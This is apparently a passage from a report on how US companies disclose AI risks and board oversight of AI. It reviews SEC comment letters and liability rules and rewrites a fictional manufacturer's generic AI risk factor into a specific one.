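Castro and colleagues report that the share of Russell 1000 companies with an AI policy had risen from about 15% to 21% by June 2026. Nearly nine in ten disclosed board oversight of cybersecurity. Castro and colleagues give no matching US figure for AI, but about seven in ten large European companies disclosed board oversight of AI.

Few US boards have created a new committee to oversee AI. In *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, an August Forum post for EY, Henderson and Smith (2026) report that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2022. Most boards have added AI to the work of an existing committee, so counting technology committees would miss most of the change in AI oversight.

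Shareholder proposals on AI remain rare. The Conference Board counted 24 at Russell 3000 companies in the 2026 season, up from 18 in 2025. Support was strongest for proposals on practical effects such as energy use, water demand and data governance, and weaker for those asking for broad governance frameworks. These findings come from a report by Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026), which the Forum carried in *2026 Proxy Season Review*.

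### How many directors know about AI

The Conference Board reported in April 2026 that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclose AI as a risk, but only 2.7% of their directors have disclosed AI expertise, up from 1.5% in 2021. It described this as a gap in board preparedness.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one figure is a share of companies and the other a share of directors. A typical S&P 500 board has about 11 members. If every board had exactly one AI expert, the share of directors with AI expertise would be only 9%. A share of 2.7% works out to about 0.3 experts per board, so nearly 30% of companies could have one if no board had two.

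Other counts give different results because they use different units and definitions. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) uses ISS data on non-executive directors, who do not help run the company.

| Source | Companies | With at least one AI-skilled director | Share of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | – | 2.7% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, through 2025 | 31% | – |
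| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000, through 2025 | 13% | – |
| ISS | 3,048 companies, January 2026 | 16% | – |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 season | 37% | 5% |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500, June 2026 | 68% | About 20% of non-executives |

ISS-Corporate's 31% is close to what the 2.7% implies. Its 68% is much harder to reconcile with Henderson and Smith's 37%, since both describe the S&P 500 in 2026. Henderson and Smith used ESGAUGE data to count companies that cite a director's AI experience in the proxy statement, while ISS-Corporate apparently uses a looser test to identify directors with AI skills. Boards cannot have appointed enough new experts in a few months to explain the gap.

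Much of the growth in reported AI experience comes from new descriptions of sitting directors. EY found that most of the Fortune 100 companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for existing board members. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of non-executive directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, compared with 63% of all non-executive directors. Some of these directors have presumably learned about AI since then, but the experience EY found in biographies ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics, and counts of directors with AI experience treat the two as equal.

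### Does oversight lag behind risk disclosure?

EY's data allow a fairer comparison than The Conference Board's because all the figures are percentages of the same set of companies. In 2024, 69% mentioned AI in a risk factor and 16% mentioned it when describing the board's risk oversight. A year later, the figures were 89% and 48%. Disclosure of oversight lags behind disclosure of risk, but the gap narrowed from 53 percentage points to 41.

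It is harder to tell whether oversight itself lags, because a company may do something without disclosing it, as EY cautioned in its 2024 edition. No rule requires companies to mention AI by name when they describe the board's role, so a board that discusses AI at every meeting can truthfully write that it oversees "all material risks". An SEC advisory committee has recommended disclosure of how boards oversee AI.

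Companies may follow practices that they do not disclose, as cybersecurity filings suggest. The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules took effect in late 2023. The share of Fortune 100 companies in EY's study that disclosed using an independent outside adviser on cybersecurity rose from 43% in 2023 to 99% in 2025. More than half of the largest US companies are unlikely to have had no such adviser in 2023, so most of those that added the disclosure probably had advisers already and began to disclose them because of the rules.

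ISS therefore goes beyond its evidence when it infers that most companies use AI in a "policy vacuum". In Morgan Stanley's April 2026 survey of 200 executives involved in AI governance worldwide, just under half said their company had fully assigned responsibility for AI across its functions, senior executives and board. Another 45% said this was in progress. These executives have a reason to describe their own work favorably, and their companies are not the ones ISS studied, but just under half is still far more than 8%.

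Only 23% of the 130 executives surveyed by The Conference Board called their board highly fluent in AI, and 25% said it had little or no fluency. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 US directors, only 27% rated specialized expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, as very important in a new board member, while 81% said the same of fitting the board's culture.

Disclosure can also make oversight look stronger than it is. In EY's study, 40% of companies named a committee in charge of AI, but only 9% said anything about how often management reports on AI to the board or a committee.

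## How the posts advise companies to write about AI

The lawyers and auditors who write for the Forum largely agree that a company writing about AI should describe its own situation and claim only what it can support. Most of the advice comes from Kingsley and colleagues and from Skadden's checklist for the 2026 season. The Forum post *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, by Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues, adds examples of what SEC staff have asked companies about AI. No single post gives all six steps below, and the sixth comes mainly from outside the Forum.

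### The steps

A company first has to find out where it uses AI. Skadden recommends that the legal, IT, risk and business teams coordinate this search and update their findings regularly. The search should also cover other companies' AI. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, points to a lawsuit in which shareholders accuse Reddit of playing down the effect of Google's AI on Reddit's business.

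Next, the company must judge which uses and risks are material. In a February 2024 speech at Yale Law School, Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, suggested that AI may be material if it comes up on earnings calls or at length in the boardroom. But a company's use of AI can also be immaterial. According to Mogilevich and colleagues, SEC staff asked one company why its early-stage AI programs were important enough to mention.

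The third step is to describe each material risk in terms of the company's own business. Kingsley and colleagues advise companies to avoid boilerplate, replace headings such as "operations" with the categories they use internally, and keep sentences to 20 words or fewer. Mogilevich and colleagues found that SEC staff had sent at least 92 comments on AI to 56 companies since 2021. About 61% of the comments asked how a company used or planned to use AI and what risks followed. Staff asked one company what it would owe its partners' customers if its AI misjudged a borrower.

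Fourth, the text should match the company's internal risk records. Large companies keep lists of their main risks for managers and directors, a practice called enterprise risk management. Kingsley and colleagues want companies to connect this process to how they draft risk factors. If managers rank a faulty AI system among the company's ten largest risks and the 10-K omits it, someone at the company should be able to explain why.

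Fifth, the company should check every claim about what its AI can do. Skadden warns against overstating the benefits of AI or the company's reliance on it. About 30% of the comments that Mogilevich and colleagues reviewed concerned unsupported or unqualified statements. SEC staff asked companies to justify calling themselves leaders in AI, and to separate what their products could do now from what the companies hoped they would do later. Staff also asked one company why its software counted as AI rather than as an ordinary algorithm.

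Finally, the posts advise companies to keep their 10-K, proxy statement and investor presentations consistent. Skadden gives this advice about tariffs and government shutdowns, not AI. Mayer Brown applies it to AI, as does White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors*, and both include websites and marketing or press releases. Contradictions may become easier to find, because the SEC's AI task force is working on tools to review disclosures faster (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*).

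### A generic risk factor, rewritten

Suppose that Alder Pump, the fictional manufacturer, adds an AI risk factor to its next 10-K, for 2025. A first draft might read:

> *The use of artificial intelligence could harm our business.* We may use artificial intelligence in our business. AI is complex and rapidly evolving, and its use could expose us to operational, legal, competitive and reputational risks. Any of these risks could materially and adversely affect our business, financial condition and results of operations.

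Nothing in this draft is about pumps. A version that follows the advice might read:

> *Our servicing software may miss failing pumps, as it did three times in 2025.* About 4,000 customers use our machine-learning software to predict when their pumps need servicing. We trained it mainly on data from water utilities, and it is less accurate in chemical plants. In 2025 it missed worn seals at three chemical plants, and we paid $60 million to settle claims. We are adding data from chemical plants, but we expect some errors to continue, and we could lose servicing contracts as a result. Those contracts brought in 22% of our revenue in 2025. We built the software on one supplier's model, which we could not replace quickly.

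| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The subcaption names the product and the failure | The old one would fit almost any company |
| "May use" AI becomes software with 4,000 customers | Alder describes this software in Item 1, so "may" contradicts its own filing |
| One cause, chemical plants, replaces four kinds of risk | Investors can see which customers are affected |
| The draft reports the three missed failures and their cost | Alder can't present them as a mere possibility |
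| A share of revenue replaces "materially and adversely" | Investors can judge how much Alder could lose |
| Alder says what it is doing about the problem | Skadden recommends describing the steps taken to reduce material risks |
| Alder says that it depends on a supplier | Gensler suggested telling investors whether a company develops its AI or buys it |

A survey would count each version as one stand-alone AI risk factor.

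### Liability for misleading statements

The main legal danger is Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead by omitting a material fact, in connection with buying or selling securities. Both the SEC and investors can sue under it, but they must show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly.

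Skadden cites as an example a case that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought in April 2025 against the founder and former chief executive of a shopping app. According to the SEC's complaint, he told investors between 2019 and 2022 that AI completed purchases in the app without human involvement. The SEC alleged that contract workers entered many of the orders by hand, that the AI could not complete purchases, and that the app's success rate was lower than he had claimed. The SEC charged him under Rule 10b-5 and a similar provision of the Securities Act of 1933.

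Kingsley and colleagues cite two earlier SEC actions. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers over false statements about their use of AI, and in June 2024 it accused a recruitment start-up of misleading investors about its customers, users and revenue. None of these AI cases concerned a large company's risk factors, so they support the advice to check capability claims much more strongly than the advice to write specific warnings.

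### The protection for cautionary language

The legal case for specific warnings rests more on the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under it, investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, if the company labels it as such and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. A company can also escape liability if investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Companies often use their risk factors as the cautionary statements, and White & Case describes well-drafted ones as "a form of free liability insurance".

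Suppose Alder forecasts that its software will cut warranty costs by a fifth. If the software then fails in chemical plants, Alder can point to its specific warning about them. The generic draft would help much less, because saying that AI is complex and evolving hardly identifies what could go wrong.

The protection applies in private lawsuits but not in SEC enforcement, and it doesn't cover statements about the present. No warning about AI's uncertain future would have protected a claim that an app already completed purchases by itself.

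Cautionary language also doesn't help much if a company warns that something "could" happen after it has happened. The SEC has brought cases over such wording, and shareholders have sued over it under Section 10(b). White & Case thinks the current SEC may be less likely to bring these cases, but shareholders can still sue. This is the strongest reason for Alder to mention the three missed failures.

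### SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major cyberattack, and its head of information security. The SEC alleged that the company had misled investors about its cybersecurity, including in its risk factors, and supported its case with internal documents that appeared to contradict the public statements. Kingsley and colleagues cite the case as a reason to align risk factors with internal risk reports.

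The case gives that advice only limited support. In July 2024 a district court dismissed most of the charges, as Kingsley and colleagues acknowledge. The judge threw out the claims about the risk factors and kept one about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC later dropped the case. White & Case see this as part of the agency's shift towards pursuing deliberately fraudulent cybersecurity disclosures.

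Still, internal documents can be just as useful to shareholders' lawyers. If Alder's engineers had emailed management about the missed seals before the company filed the generic draft, those emails would be valuable evidence. A company can find such discrepancies with little effort by comparing the 10-K with its internal records before filing.

### From Gensler to Atkins

Gensler's 2024 SEC speech influenced much of the Forum's advice. He said that investors benefit from disclosures "particularized to the company, not from boilerplate language", and that claims about a company's prospects need a reasonable basis.

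In June 2024, the director of the SEC division that reviews company filings published *The State of Disclosure Review* (Gerding, 2024). He said that staff would consider whether a company defined AI clearly, gave tailored disclosures, discussed its own use of AI instead of "generic buzz", and had a reasonable basis for its claims. The statement had no legal force.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, voted on 4 December 2025 to recommend that the SEC require companies to define AI, disclose any board oversight of it, and report how they use it. Companies would also report its material effects on their internal operations and dealings with consumers. The committee argued that inconsistent disclosures made companies hard to compare.

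The D&O Diary reported that Atkins, Gensler's successor, told the committee the existing rules were enough. Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why disclosures should be uniform when companies use AI in different ways, and warned that a rule on board oversight could push companies to set up unnecessary oversight bodies. Her first objection is weaker against the proposed definition, because two companies can use AI in different ways and still both tell investors what they mean by the term.

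In January 2026 Atkins invited the public to suggest changes to Regulation S-K by 13 April, aiming to require only material information. The following month he called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Besides the standardized set of baseline risks, he raised the idea of a safe harbor, or legal protection from some lawsuits over risk disclosure. In March he said that disclosure "checklists" were no substitute for judging materiality, but noted that the SEC had acted against exaggerated claims about AI.

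Atkins and Gensler therefore agree about what a good AI disclosure looks like, and the advice for a company drafting its next 10-K has barely changed. They differ on how to get companies to write one. Gensler urged them to be specific under the existing rules, while Atkins also wants to reduce the legal pressure to list everything.

The risk of enforcement is harder to judge. SEC enforcement actions fell 40% in two years, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). But the SEC still lists violations that compromise "the integrity of disclosures" among its priorities, and two-thirds of its stand-alone actions in 2026 charged at least one individual. WilmerHale expects the enforcement staff to become more active.

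David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director since May 2026, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures amid worries about an AI bubble, and that "enforcement will be present" where investors don't get material information (Prentice (2026), *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 30 October). He also said that SEC attorneys were looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. So a company could get into trouble for saying too little about AI as well as for exaggerating.

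### Do companies follow the advice?

The Maastricht researchers concluded that many AI risk disclosures were generic or lacked detail on how the company was addressing the risk. Generic disclosure is the more serious problem, because under Item 105 companies must explain their risks but need not say how they are addressing them.

Deloitte's page counts also suggest that companies have changed little, since the average risk section grew by a page and a half after the 2020 reform that was meant to shorten it. More than a page of that growth came in the first year, and Kingsley and colleagues attribute some of the early increase to new risk factors on COVID-19 and climate, so AI did not cause most of the growth.

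Between the third and fourth years, the average length grew by only a tenth of a page. In roughly the same period, The Conference Board's count of S&P 500 companies disclosing an AI risk rose almost fivefold. Some companies may have cut old text about COVID-19 to make room, but many probably added only a sentence or two about AI.

Length is a poor measure of quality. Alder's specific risk factor is about twice as long as the generic one. A company can be both brief and detailed, as the SEC wants, only by deleting other risks, which its lawyers have good reasons to resist.

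### The case for cautious wording

When a company's share price falls after bad news, shareholders may sue and claim that the company should have warned them. Adding a risk factor takes almost no effort and might help defeat such a claim. In a speech quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), Atkins blames this incentive for companies' efforts to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency".

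Business groups have asked for more protection. The US Chamber of Commerce wants a safe harbor for events that would affect most companies, and the stock exchange operator Nasdaq wants the rules to state that risk factors are only forward-looking, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Nasdaq's proposal could make it harder to sue a company that describes a past failure as a future possibility. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what it plans to do about it.

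Fear of lawsuits is a better reason to list many risks than to describe them vaguely, since the 1995 law protects only meaningful warnings. But specific wording also has legal drawbacks. Alder would have to check its customer numbers and revenue share every year, and a customer suing over a failed pump could quote the company's admission that the software is less accurate in chemical plants.

Comparison with peers also discourages candor. If Alder is the only pump maker to report missed failures, investors may conclude that its software is worse than its competitors', when the competitors may just have disclosed less. Copying the industry's usual wording avoids that problem. The risk of looking worse is an argument for the committee's approach over Atkins's, because a requirement that applied to every company would put the first candid one at less of a disadvantage.

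Commercial secrecy is a narrower concern. A rival could use Alder's risk factor to win over chemical companies, and naming the AI supplier could weaken Alder's position when the contract comes up for renewal. Alder can tell investors that the failures cost it $60 million without disclosing the supplier's name, the software's error rate or the customers involved, all of which the rewritten version leaves out.
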